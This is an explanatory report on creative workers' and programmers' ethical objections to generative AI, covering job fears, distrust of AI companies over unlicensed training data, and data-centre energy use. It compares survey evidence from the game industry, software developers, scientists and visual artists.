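# Why creative professionals object to generative AI: jobs, distrust of AI companies and environmental cost

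## What creative workers object to and how it is studied

Generative AI is software trained on large collections of existing work to produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI system for text and code, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An image generator, such as Midjourney or Adobe Firefly, produces pictures. Since 2022 many illustrators, designers, writers and programmers have objected to these tools on ethical grounds, and some refuse to use them. They fear losing paid work, distrust the AI companies (the firms that build or sell the systems, which some studies call vendors), and object to the amount of energy and water that data centres use.

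### How the models depend on existing work

An LLM begins as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how training changes them. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the token the author actually wrote, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. Training on the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, for example, makes "foolishness" slightly more likely to follow "it was the age of". Over a vast number of these steps, the model becomes good at continuing almost any text.

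Many image generators learn from captioned pictures. Developers add random noise to a picture and train the model to predict the noise so that the software can subtract it. A model that does this well can turn pure noise and a caption into a new picture.

Both methods need enormous amounts of material. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, told the Copyright Office that they had trained it on a filtered set of two billion captioned pictures. In 2022, Google researchers trained a language model on text that included four million books. Developers also want good material, which leads them to professional work. They value books because someone has edited them, and they select "aesthetic" subsets of scraped pictures (those copied from the web in bulk with automated tools). LAION, a group that published a very large set of captioned images, treated watermarks as a defect and flagged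 any picture that its software rated more than 80% likely to carry one. When developers clean text, they sometimes remove the author's name and the copyright line along with navigation text such as "next" buttons.

Illustrators, writers, designers and programmers publish work online, where scrapers can collect it, and the trained models then produce the same kind of work these people sell. A plumber's advice may also be in the training text, but an LLM cannot do a plumber's physical work. Programmers differ somewhat because many publish code under licences that allow reuse, often on condition of credit.

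### From 2022 to late 2026

Midjourney, OpenAI and Stability AI opened image generators to the public in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year. In February 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in a US federal court, one of dozens of American copyright suits over AI. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike the same year, partly over AI. In August 2023 the US Copyright Office asked for public comments on AI and copyright and received more than 10,000. The British government opened a consultation in December 2024. At that stage it preferred to let AI companies train on any work whose owner had not opted out.

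In *Dream Machine*, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) treat two events in the last days of September 2025 as a turning point for the creative industries. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, and a company called Particle6 presented a synthetic actress, Tilly Norwood, at the Zurich Film Festival. The actors' unions SAG-AFTRA in the United States and Equity in Britain both condemned the presentation. In January 2026 the music site Bandcamp banned AI music, and nearly 800 creators signed a declaration with the line "Stealing our work is not innovation." When the British government published its report on 18 March 2026, it had no preferred option, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) pointed out that the report changed no law.

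During 2026 the dispute also spread to data centres. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports that by November, authorities in New York State, San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton and Thailand had temporarily halted data-centre construction, and opposition to new centres had become one of the most bipartisan issues in the US midterm elections.

### The objections in their strongest form

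The argument about jobs is that generative AI takes work from the people whose work made it possible. For example, a publisher can generate a cover with a model trained on illustrators' work instead of hiring an illustrator. Creative workers can also lose income without losing their jobs. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), a study of digital painting in China, cites research in which efficiency gains put pressure on pay rates, especially for freelancers and people early in their careers. The argument applies even if the tools are bad. One artist whom Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* said that employers were putting artists out of work because they falsely believed that AI could do the job. The usual reply is that AI also makes creative workers more productive. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*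 (2026), an assessment of the economic effects of changing copyright law, allows for both possibilities. Only evidence about actual work and pay can show which effect is larger.

Distrust of AI companies centres on the complaint that they trained models on people's work without permission, credit or payment. This is often the most common objection in studies. It also ranks first in *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), even though the report comes from Adobe, which sells an image generator. Among the "Deliberate Skeptics", a group that Adobe puts at a tenth of all creatives, 97% said that AI should not train on artists' work without consent. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), a paper from Sony AI, treats consent and control as preconditions for payment, which makes sense because people cannot charge for a use that they had no power to refuse.

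The complaint belongs under distrust because a better consent form would not settle it for everyone. One artist told Taylor and colleagues that you cannot be certain a company respects your choice when you opt out. AI companies have made this worse by disclosing their training data unevenly, so owners often cannot find out whether a particular work was used. Some people defend unlicensed training by arguing that nobody could practically license material of this volume and variety, and that requiring licences would hold back a transformative technology. An illustrator can accept this argument about practicality and still think that her permission was required.

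Objectors often also demand that fellow objectors disclose their use of generative AI to clients, employers or audiences.

The environmental objection concerns electricity and water use and, unlike the other two objections, has no special connection with creative work. Luccioni and LaCroix attribute the building of giant data centres to a belief, common among AI developers, that models improve as they grow. Bigger models need more computing power, and the expansion has strained local power grids and water supplies. The strongest form of the objection is that people living near data centres bear this strain so that others can generate pictures and text they could have made without AI, and that every user adds to the demand. Someone can hold this view while believing that a single request uses little electricity or water. The disagreement is then partly about how much AI uses, which engineers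 can measure, and partly about whether contributing slightly to a large harm is a reason to abstain.

### Ethical and practical objections

An ethical objection to a tool is one that would remain even if the tool worked well for the user. A practical objection concerns the tool's quality, price, accuracy or fit with the work. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, a survey by Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), includes an example of each. One illustrator experimented with Midjourney and a similar tool, NightCafe, during their test phase and stopped after learning that the companies had taken art without the artists' permission. Another tried to make still images and short animations with AI tools and gave up because the tools never produced usable results. Both count as people who tried AI and abandoned it, but a better model could win back only the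 second.

The distinction between quality objections and ethical ones matters for any forecast of adoption, because the tools keep improving. A 2023 complaint about mangled hands or invented citations may no longer apply. Better tools do not resolve the consent objection, because a model's quality has no bearing on whether its developers asked permission. Fear for jobs grows with quality, because a tool that does the work well is a more credible replacement for a worker. Progress could increase or reduce environmental harm, depending on whether efficiency gains outrun growth in use. Ethical objections can also weaken, but for other reasons, such as a licensed training set or a union contract that protects jobs.

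The same fact can also prompt both moral and practical objections. An illustrator can object to unlicensed training because she thinks it is wrong, while the publisher who commissions her can object because it is a legal risk. Some clients in the survey by Jiang and colleagues discouraged AI because of copyright and confidentiality, a practical objection that leads to the same ban as a moral one.

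*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* tests how firmly people hold their ethical objections to four uses of AI by asking opponents whether they would change their minds if AI proved beneficial. Most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said their view would stay the same. An earlier abstract of the paper lists AI-generated art among the uses where most opponents disregarded risks and benefits. The researchers call this "consequence insensitivity" and treat it as the hallmark of moral conviction, according to Marginal Revolution's blog summary, *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026).

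That test is narrower than the definition above. An illustrator who opposes AI because it puts her colleagues out of work would presumably stop objecting if they kept their jobs. Her objection is ethical even though it is entirely about consequences. The participants were also members of the public rather than working artists, and they were predicting how they would react to a hypothetical situation.

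Non-use means not using generative AI for any reason. Refusal means deliberately not using it, or limiting its use, on principle. Only some non-users are refusers, so researchers can learn little about objections from a count of non-users unless they also ask why those people don't use it.

### Four questions that reports often merge

Researchers ask creative workers what they think of AI in general, how it is affecting their industry, how it has affected their own work, and whether they use it. A concept artist could consistently dislike AI, expect it to badly damage her industry, have lost no work to it so far, and use a chatbot to write invoices. Jiang and colleagues covered use, attitudes, workplace experience and career effects in separate parts of their questionnaire for this or a similar reason. News reports tend to combine the answers into a single verdict for or against AI.

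Opinion of AI in general is the hardest of the four to interpret. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" has no fixed meaning. It can refer to a method, a product, an industry or a science-fiction machine, and speakers switch between these meanings without saying so. Narrower terms help only partly. The artists Taylor and colleagues interviewed took "generative AI" to mean systems that respond to typed requests, such as Midjourney and ChatGPT. Someone who understands the term that way may say they never use generative AI even though they work in Photoshop, which now has generative features built in. Answers about use also depend on the task, since some artists who would not generate an image will use an LLM to transcribe a meeting.

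Woodbridge and O'Hare compare two figures. In an Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries, 86% said they used creative generative AI. In the British consultation, 88% of those who answered through the online portal wanted AI companies to license work in every case. Both figures can be right, because the first is about use and the second is about what the law should require. They come from different groups of people, so they don't show how many creators both use AI and want AI companies to license work.

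### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys can count opinions and compare groups, but most surveys of creative workers rely on people who chose to respond, so strong views may be over-represented. Jiang and colleagues took more care than most when they recruited 378 visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026, asking those who came through social media for proof that they were professionals, such as a portfolio. But they had advertised the survey as a study of effects on the workplace, and they acknowledge that this may have attracted people with stronger and more negative views. Studies about using AI can have the opposite bias, because the harshest critics may stay away. In public consultations, replies may not be independent of one another. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* notes that many individual replies repeated or built upon template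 letters, so the number of replies overstates the number of independently formed opinions.

Surveys are also unreliable on facts that respondents have little means of checking. The British economic assessment cites a report by the Independent Society of Musicians in which 99% of the creators surveyed said that AI companies had scraped their work without consent. It also cites a survey by an organisation that manages artists' rights, in which 22% identified such use and 63% were unsure. The difference probably reflects who answered and how each survey asked the question more than what the companies did.

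Open-text answers, which respondents write in their own words and researchers then sort into themes, can bring up reasons that no one thought to put on a list. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), 210 scientists who program explained in writing why they did not regularly use AI for it. One researcher drafted the themes, a second reviewed the same replies, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Their label "not needed" covered both scientists whose programming was too simple to require help and those who already had resources that did the same job. However, a respondent who doesn't mention the environment may still care about it, and the question went only to people who had not tried the tools or did not use them regularly, so it did not capture any misgivings among regular users. One remedy is to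 work in two stages. In research that BYU News described in *BYU study finds the real reasons why some people choose not to use artificial intelligence*, people first wrote about occasions when they had chosen not to use generative AI. The researchers then built a second survey from those accounts, with separate ratings for ethical worries and perceived risk.

Interviews are better at showing how one reason leads to another. In the spring of 2024, Taylor and colleagues spoke with 15 queer artists for about an hour each, long enough to learn that someone who objects to training without consent would not be reassured by an opt-out. But a sample of 15 is too small to show how common a view is, and only one of these artists made a living mainly from art. Literature reviews combine many small studies but have the same gaps as those studies. *Perceptions and integration of generative artificial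 intelligence in creative practices and industries* (Tsao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 papers, all in English and none later than March 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology.

None of these methods can establish that anyone lost work because of AI. To investigate that, researchers use labour-market records such as job advertisements, payrolls and postings on freelance sites. These show changes in work and pay regardless of what people believe about them. They seldom give a cause, so a fall in illustration jobs means little until researchers compare it with the trend in similar jobs that AI cannot do. The records may also miss private commissions entirely.

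Court and company records are the best source on how AI companies obtained their training material, because lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents they would not otherwise publish. These records mostly cover companies that have been sued, and a complaint contains only one side's allegations, which a court may later reject.

Physical measurement means metering the electricity a computer draws, or the water a data centre uses for cooling, while a model runs. A good measurement establishes how much a given model used on given equipment, but it soon becomes outdated as models and equipment change. It cannot determine whether the result was worth the resources used.

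In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a tool, or show them the same picture under different labels, so that any difference between the groups comes from what the researchers changed. Experiments therefore give the strongest evidence of cause, but they are often the furthest from working life. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which programmers who used an AI assistant understood the code less well and were not significantly faster on average. The experiment is informative about learning on the job, but it could not show whether employers would have hired fewer programmers.

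## Surveys of game developers and programmers

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual trade event in San Francisco, publishes a yearly survey of people who work in video games. The industry is useful for comparing objections to generative AI across professions because artists, writers, designers and programmers work on the same product, often for the same employer. GDC has asked respondents about generative AI's impact on the game industry since 2024, and opinion has turned sharply against the technology. In GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), 52% of more than 2,300 respondents called the impact negative.

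| Report | Negative | Mixed | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18% | 57% | 21% |
| 2025 | 30% | 51% | 13% |
| 2026 | 52% | 30% | 7% |

The rows add up to less than 100% because some respondents saw no impact or had no opinion. The latest 22-point rise in "negative" answers came with a 21-point fall in "mixed" ones.

GDC's *2024 State of the Game Industry* (2024) asked over 3,000 developers what impact generative AI *will have*, but by 2026 the survey was asking what impact it *is having*. The organisers also redesigned the survey for 2026, with separate questionnaires for developers, marketers, executives and investors. They still compared the AI figures with those from earlier years, although they warn that reliable year-on-year comparisons will not be possible until 2027.

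The rise in the negative share is still hard to doubt. The share had already gone from 18% to 30% before the redesign. GDC was also trying to reach more people on the business side, who tend to like AI more than developers do, so their answers should have lowered the negative share. The exact size of the rise is less certain. GDC's 3-point margin of error covers only random sampling error, and people with a grievance may be more likely to answer a survey about the state of their industry. More than half of the respondents (54%) live in the United States.

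### Who dislikes the tools and who uses them

The people who make the games are the most negative. In 2026, 64% of workers in visual and technical art and 63% in game design and narrative thought generative AI was having a negative impact. Programmers were nearly as negative, at 59%. Executives and people in business operations were the most favourable, but only 19% of each group called the impact positive.

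Overall, 36% of respondents use generative AI in their jobs. The share is 30% at game studios and 58% at publishers, support firms and marketing agencies. Upper managers, who have the most say over whether a company adopts the tools, are more likely to use them (47%) than lower-level staff (29%), whose work the tools might do.

In GDC's survey, the groups that use generative AI most have the mildest opinions of it. This doesn't support GDC's comment, made when introducing its opinion figures, that game professionals seem to like the technology less the more they know about it. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether use softens opinion or mild opinion leads to use. The nature of the work may also explain both, because generating a character replaces the main work of a concept artist, while a manager can use ChatGPT just for chores such as drafting emails.

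Few respondents use the tools to make parts of a game. Among those who use generative AI, 81% use it for research or brainstorming, 47% for emails and other daily tasks, and 47% for help with code. Only 19% use it to generate assets, the pictures, models and sounds that go into a game, and 5% use it for features that players see. Since 36% of respondents use generative AI, about 7% of the whole sample generate assets with it. One solo developer in Washington State said they could not compete without some AI but refused to put its output in the game.

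Game workers' opinions of generative AI have also changed much more than their use of it. In 2024, when GDC asked whether respondents' companies were using generative AI, 31% answered that they used it themselves. By 2026 that figure had risen only five points, to 36%, while the share with a negative view had almost tripled.

### What employers allow

Many game workers do not decide for themselves whether to use generative AI. The share of respondents who said their company had a policy on it rose from 51% in 2024 to 78% in 2026. Most of these policies permit some use. In 2026, 28% of respondents described use as optional, and 22% said their employer allowed only some tools, up from 7% in 2024. Another 16% worked where generative AI was banned, up from 12%, and 6% worked where it was mandatory, up from 2%. In 2024, bans were more common at the biggest-budget (AAA) studios (21%) than at independent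 ones (9%).

Not all non-users of generative AI have chosen to avoid it, partly because some employers ban it. In the 2026 sample, 64% do not use it at work, and bans would account for a quarter of these non-users if everyone under a ban obeyed it. A senior artist in Germany told GDC that their employer allowed no AI tools and that they agreed with the decision, though they did not know the reasons for it. This artist would presumably not use the tools even without the ban.

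### Reasons in respondents' own words

In 2026, GDC asked an open-ended question about which considerations or values guide respondents' decisions about whether, when and how to use generative AI at work. More than 1,600 people answered, about 70% of the sample. Around 30% of them, nearly 500 people or about a fifth of everyone surveyed, opposed using AI tools in any capacity. Their biggest concerns were the sourcing of training data, energy consumption and the risk that AI will replace jobs, including creative ones. Some of the other answers supported AI for non-creative tasks such as code assistance and prototyping.

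GDC sorted the answers with its own internal AI tool. The organisers call the method sentiment analysis, meaning that software labels each answer by the attitude it expresses. They published no human check of the labels and no count for each issue, so nobody outside GDC can tell whether data sourcing came far ahead of jobs or level with them. Some answers are also hard to label. The owner of a Norwegian studio wrote that the company might be interested in a tool that was ethically sourced, practical and likely to last five years, but had no use for asset generators because making the game was the joy of the work. A reader could classify this as outright opposition, conditional interest or a matter of taste.

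The 30% is therefore a rough figure. The issues are better supported, because the answers GDC printed raise them explicitly. A former senior artist in Washington State, laid off within the previous year, wrote that generative AI was "built on theft and plagiarism" and used "insane amounts of energy". A former production manager in California, also recently laid off, thought the only problem it solved was that rich people have to pay poorer ones.

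GDC also put the 1,600 answers back into its AI tool and asked whether game professionals should use generative AI. The tool produced advice that favoured using it for specific non-creative tasks and strongly discouraged using it in creative work, on ethical, legal, environmental and reputational grounds. The organisers presented this as a thought experiment, and the output only paraphrases the answers, so it adds no new evidence.

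Ethical concern was widespread well before opinion turned. In 2024, 42% of respondents were very concerned about the ethics of using generative AI in games and another 42% were somewhat concerned, but only 18% expected it to have a negative impact on the industry. At least 66% of the sample therefore had ethical concerns without expecting overall harm to the industry. A plausible explanation for the later figures is that many people who already had concerns stopped thinking the benefits would make up for them.

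### Which worries came first

In 2024 GDC summarised developers' written concerns as layoffs, copyright infringement and training on data obtained without creators' consent. Energy was not in that summary, but two years later it was one of the three biggest issues among opponents of generative AI. The 2024 question asked about concerns and the later one about values, so the contrast is only suggestive. Older research on the industry is consistent with it.

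For *An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation* (2023), Vimpari, Kultima and colleagues interviewed 14 people from 12 Finnish game studios about image generators in November and December 2022, when the tools had been open to the public for only a few months. Most interviewees were impressed or interested, but most also worried that people would lose their jobs. Only some admitted to being scared themselves, while the majority knew or expected that others were. More than half raised ethical concerns, mainly about copyright, and many felt uneasy using a system trained on fellow artists' work without adequate compensation. More than half kept generated images out of the final product for legal and ethical reasons.

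Vimpari and colleagues describe one lead artist in their study as rejecting AI systems altogether because he found them unethical. He did say that he had "hit a wall" with AI art, but he also said that he used the systems weekly. His rule was to take only a starting point or a new direction from them and never a finished image, because a finished image would take work from people who had spent years on their craft. He still counts as refusing AI under the definition used here, which includes limits on use.

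The interviews record the first reaction and are weak evidence of current opinion. Those interviewed worked in one country, half of them came through the researchers' own networks, and the image generators they used have since improved greatly. The interviewees were mostly pragmatic, which Vimpari and colleagues attribute to the industry being used to embracing new tools. That attitude is much closer to the 2024 survey result, when 57% answered "mixed", than to the 2026 result, when 52% answered "negative".

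Ternar, Denisova and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Game Development*, combined the Finnish study with nine other qualitative studies published up to June 2025. They used meta-ethnography, which identifies where research teams' interpretations of their interviews or observations agree with, extend or contradict one another, and builds an overall account from them. The studies' findings on ethics were largely consistent. Developers worried about legal uncertainty, originality, data ownership and job security, and some avoided AI tools where they saw job loss as a credible threat. Solo developers had other career worries, including that time spent learning and checking the tools would not be worthwhile. This part of the synthesis does not cover energy use.

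The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Ternar and colleagues rated each study's quality and found medium to strong methodological weaknesses in more than half. Several studied students or hobbyists, and in one, two academics logged their own ten-day project. The synthesis is a fair guide to which worries game developers raised up to mid-2025, but it can't show how many developers held each one.

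### Layoffs and the fear of replacement

The respondents who fear losing their jobs work in an industry that has been laying people off for years. In the 2026 survey, 17% of respondents had been laid off in the previous 12 months and another 11% in the 12 months before that. In the United States, a third had been laid off over the two years. Of those laid off, 48% had not found new work.

Employers seldom blamed AI for layoffs. GDC asked people affected by layoffs to choose up to three reasons their current or former company had given. Company restructuring came first at 43%, followed by budget cuts and market conditions at 38% each and cancelled projects at 32%. Only 6% named automation or AI, the same share as mergers and tariffs.

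An employer's stated reason for layoffs is weak evidence of the real one. "Restructuring" can include reorganising a team around AI, and a company may prefer the vaguer word. Workers gave a wider range of causes in more than 1,200 written answers, including mismanagement, greed, unrealistic expectations, the economy and the adoption of AI tools. A senior programmer in India said AI could lead to layoffs because investors want quick returns from game companies so that they can move the money into generative AI. Such layoffs would not count as automation, since AI would not be doing the workers' jobs, but the people affected could still reasonably resent AI for them.

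The timing also suggests that AI did not start the decline. Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, collect estimates of the industry's layoffs, which rose from about 8,500 in 2022 to 10,500 in 2023 and 15,650 in 2024, then fell to 9,200 in 2025. Most of 2022 had passed before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In GDC's 2024 report, the market research firm Omdia offered the end of the pandemic boom as an explanation. Players spent about $50 billion more than expected on games in 2020 and 2021, and companies that had hired for the boom cut staff when spending fell back to its old trend. Madanamootoo and Alla, who both co-founded AI companies, think it is impossible to tell from the available evidence whether AI causes layoffs.

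The estimates also complicate any simple link between layoffs and opinion. They fall by about 40% between 2024 and 2025, while negative views of AI grew fastest between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. GDC's respondents reported more layoffs in the latest year, so the two sources disagree about whether conditions were improving. Neither can separate layoffs caused by AI from other layoffs. The survey does show that people are judging AI in a difficult job market. When nearly half of laid-off colleagues are still looking for work, a tool that is supposed to let fewer people produce the same output is alarming even if it hasn't replaced anyone yet. Among a small group of students GDC surveyed, 74% were concerned about their job prospects, and some mentioned displacement by AI.

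### Software developers outside games

Programmers in general are much more favourable towards AI tools than programmers in games. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its annual survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Of the 14,428 people who answered a question about their attitude to using AI tools in their work, 62% were favourable and about 21% unfavourable, including 7% who were very unfavourable. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

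The contrast with the 59% of game programmers who see a negative impact comes partly from the questions. GDC asked about an industry and Stack Overflow about a tool at work, and a developer can enjoy a coding assistant while believing that AI is ruining games. The questions don't explain the difference in use as easily. Only 30% of people at game studios use generative AI, though that figure includes artists and designers as well as programmers. Game programmers work beside artists whose pictures may be in the training data, and their industry has had heavy layoffs. Both could make them warier than people who do similar technical work at a bank, though neither survey tested this.

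Stack Overflow's sample probably leans towards people who are comfortable with AI tools. The statistics site Our World in Data points out that respondents are not a random sample, because frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. It also notes that the question about use changed in 2026, from AI tools in the development process to AI tools or agents in one's role at work. The number of responses fell from the more than 49,000 that Stack Overflow (2025) announced the year before, so a change in who answers could explain some of the reported growth in favourable views. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in AI, since it sells licences to its archive of answers for improving AI.

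Programmers have their own objection about consent, which concerns that archive. Volunteers wrote its answers, and Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) criticizes chatbots and AI search summaries for using them without always properly crediting the writers. Illustrators make a similar complaint, but programmers on the site were giving their answers away and mostly lose recognition rather than a fee.

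Surveys of software developers provide little evidence about ethical reasons for not using AI. Stack Overflow's overview of its 2026 results covers how favourably developers view AI and how far they trust its output, but not why a fifth view it unfavourably. Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* reports that 62% in the 2025 survey had "ethical or security concerns" about AI-generated code. That figure can't serve as a measure of ethical objection, because it counts a developer worried only about hackers the same as one who thinks the training was theft.

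Developers' highest-ranked concerns are practical or professional. JetBrains, which makes programming software, surveyed 24,534 developers for its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025). According to JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), their fears centred on losing control, on the quality, reliability and security of code, and on keeping their sense of competence. In a smaller survey described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), the biggest barrier to learning with AI was lack of trust in the results, cited by 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users. Distrust here means doubt about whether an answer is correct, which has almost nothing to do with artists' distrust of AI companies.

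These developers still fear for their jobs. *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar article, reports that developers increasingly distrust how AI may affect their jobs. A third of the respondents in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey were unhappy at work. Developers thus like the tools more than the working life that has come with them.

### Scientists and students who write code

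The best count of ethical reasons comes from people outside both the software industry and the creative professions. Between 10 July and 25 August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who program as part of their research. Most were at American universities, 331 were graduate student research assistants, and only 21 called themselves research software engineers. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and online communities, so this was a convenience sample.

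Of the 210 respondents who explained why they did not regularly use generative AI for programming, 45 (21%) gave ethical reasons. The same number cited self-reliance, the wish to learn to program without help, and no reason was more common. Others had too little need for the tools (42), found that they saved no time (41) or found them inaccurate (40). About 5% of all the scientists surveyed gave an ethical reason, which is a minimum because the survey did not ask regular users this question.

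O'Brien and colleagues divided the ethical replies into subthemes, and a reply could belong to more than one. The environment came up in 25 replies and the conduct of AI companies in 24. Some people who objected to the companies' conduct called AI training theft or said it broke copyright. General mistrust of AI systems appeared in 13 replies, professional standards and the decline of code quality across the field in 5 each, and the loss of programming skills in 2.

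Some of these replies would not count as ethical objections under the definition used here. The researchers' example of general mistrust is a scientist who said that AI has "serious limitations", which is a complaint about quality. A scientist who wrote that the environmental and social impacts were not worth "the small amount of time they would save me" did raise an ethical objection, but might reconsider if the tools saved a great deal of time.

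The balance has probably shifted, because coding tools have improved greatly since the summer of 2025. If the scientists who complained about accuracy and wasted time now use AI, ethical objectors would make up a larger share of the remaining non-users, even if no scientist had changed their mind about the ethics.

Ethical and environmental objections also appear, less prominently, in a survey of students. *Conversational AI as a Coding Assistant* (Akhoroz and Yildirim, 2025) refers to "programmers", but its respondents were 143 computer science students taking a game development course at an American university, with an average age of 21. Of these, 31 (22%) said they had not used an LLM for coding in the previous two weeks. Some found the course materials sufficient, wanted to work things out for themselves or saw no need, while others feared that they would not learn or did not trust the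 answers. A "smaller subset", whose size the paper does not give, had ethical, environmental or ideological reasons. One of the paper's two examples of these reasons is about academic integrity, which for a student is hard to separate from learning the subject.

### How the weight of each objection differs

People worry most about losing their jobs when AI might take over the task they are paid to do. Job loss is one of the main issues for game workers, and most of the Finnish interviewees were already worried about it in 2022. It is not a subtheme among the scientists, and the closest concern, losing programming skills, appears in only two of their replies. A game studio that can generate textures may not need a texture artist, whereas a biologist who gets code from a chatbot is still needed for the biology.

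Some game workers and scientists object to AI models being trained on people's work without consent. The game workers often have particular people in mind, such as fellow artists whose pictures trained the model, while the scientists tended to treat the lack of consent as part of a broader judgement that AI companies behave immorally. Software developers in general may object too, but the main surveys of them have not measured this separately.

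Of the objections, energy use depends least on occupation. It was among the three biggest issues for opponents in games, level with the conduct of AI companies among the scientists, and the reason given by one of the two students whom Akhoroz and Yildirim quote on ethics. People can object to AI's energy use even if their work isn't in a training set and their job isn't threatened, which may be why some people who don't share the other objections hold this one.

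Overall opposition is also much more common among game developers than among scientists. About a fifth of GDC's respondents wrote that they opposed using AI in any capacity, while 5% of scientists gave an ethical reason for not using it. The comparison is inexact because GDC's fifth may include people who oppose AI only because they think the tools are bad, and the 5% excludes scientists who use AI but have misgivings.

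Respondents also often had more than one objection. The 45 replies from scientists that raised ethical concerns received 74 subtheme labels in total. The student who objected to AI on environmental grounds said in the same answer that they never retained anything they learned from it, so cleaner data centres alone would not have changed their mind.

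## Surveys of artists and designers, and why their results differ

Three surveys of artists and designers published in 2026 had widely different headline results. Jiang and colleagues found that 99% of 378 professional visual artists disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. Adobe announced that 86% of nearly 2,000 creatives in the United States, Britain and Japan found AI positive for their work. The Strategic National Arts Alumni Project (SNAAP), a nonprofit at the University of Texas at Austin, surveyed more than 2,000 American arts and design graduates in late 2025. According to Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?*, 90% of those graduates were sceptical of generative AI, yet 52% already used it professionally.

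| | Jiang and colleagues | Adobe | SNAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 378 visual artists, 59% of them in the US | Nearly 2,000 creatives in the US, UK and Japan | Over 2,000 US arts and design graduates |
| Run by | University researchers, one of them an illustrator | A company that sells AI tools | An arts nonprofit |
| Opinion | 99% dislike generative AI | 50% of US professionals are excited about AI, about 20% sceptical or opposed | 90% are sceptical of it |
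| Use at work | 15% ever use it | About 30% use it daily | 52% use it |

### Opinion and use

In a survey by Jiang and colleagues, 92% of artists strongly disliked generative AI. But 45% came across AI-generated images in their work every day and another 25% every week, sometimes because a client sent one as a starting point.

Most also believe that AI has damaged their careers. In the same survey, 80% thought they were competing with it, 75% that it had made their jobs or clientele less secure, and 90% that it had reduced their opportunities to earn. Fewer (54%) said it had lowered their income, and 43% gave a neutral answer. The 54% is the firmer figure, because artists can check their income against their accounts but often never hear about the commissions they lose. It still depends on artists being right that AI was the cause, and Gallup describes research that has found little evidence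 so far of a broad fall in artists' earnings.

Adobe sorted its respondents into four groups by their attitudes to AI and their use of it. The "AI Champions" (25%) are the keenest, and 47% of them use AI every day. The "Enthusiastic Converts" (24%) also like it, which Adobe attributes to experience, and the "Pragmatic Middle" (41%) are open to AI but unconvinced. Only 4% of the "Deliberate Skeptics" (10%) use AI daily, 56% say it has been negative for their work, and nearly half have ten or more years of experience.

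That 10% understates the doubt in Adobe's own data. Among American creative professionals, 50% were excited about AI and 30% were mostly open to it, leaving about a fifth sceptical or strictly against it. Many of these doubters are probably in the Pragmatic Middle. Fewer professionals were excited in Britain (36%) and Japan (30%).

Adobe's web page gives 86% as the share of all creatives who say AI has been positive for their work, but the full report gives that figure for the Pragmatic Middle alone. In the other groups, at least 78% of Champions and 90% of Converts were positive, and at most 44% of Skeptics were, since 56% were negative. The overall share is therefore roughly between 76% and 86%, which is still a large majority, and it reaches 86% only if every Champion was positive and no Skeptic was neutral. The web page also gives daily use as 38%, while the four groups average about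 30%. Since 38% is close to the figures for American professionals, some of the page's overall numbers may describe Americans only.

If 90% of the graduates in SNAAP's survey are sceptical and 52% use AI professionally, at least 42% must be sceptics who use it. Being sceptical of a tool's output is also much milder than opposing the tool.

*Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, by Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, surveyed 459 artists between March and September 2023 and found a similar mixture of views on AI art. Of these artists, 62% saw it as a threat to art workers, 45% saw it as a positive development for art, and 22% agreed with both statements. Artists who had used AI art tools were less likely to see a threat.

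The two samples are too different for the gap between the 62% and the 99% to show that artists, like game workers, have turned against AI since 2023. About half of Lovato and colleagues' respondents came from a panel run by Qualtrics, a survey company, and only nine of the 459 were illustrators. Most of the artists whom Jiang and colleagues quote call themselves illustrators.

### Clients, employers and ways of refusing

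The artists' clients and bosses were much less united on generative AI than the artists were. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their bosses or clients neither encouraged nor discouraged its use, and the rest were split about evenly between being encouraged and being discouraged. Some artists chose "neither" because they got mixed messages. One illustrator's publishing clients strictly enforced a ban, while the illustrator's advertising clients were more relaxed.

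Artists who were discouraged from using AI at work were mostly freelancers or dealt directly with clients. Clients usually objected because of copyright, quality and reputation. People who buy from artists at conventions or commission a picture for themselves often prefer human work, and many conventions ban AI from the areas where artists sell. Pressure to use AI came more often from employers, who expected it to save time. One respondent's former boss said that employees who wanted a future in the company needed to embrace AI. Every department that tried it as directed reported that it did some things fine and others much worse, but management still told them to use it.

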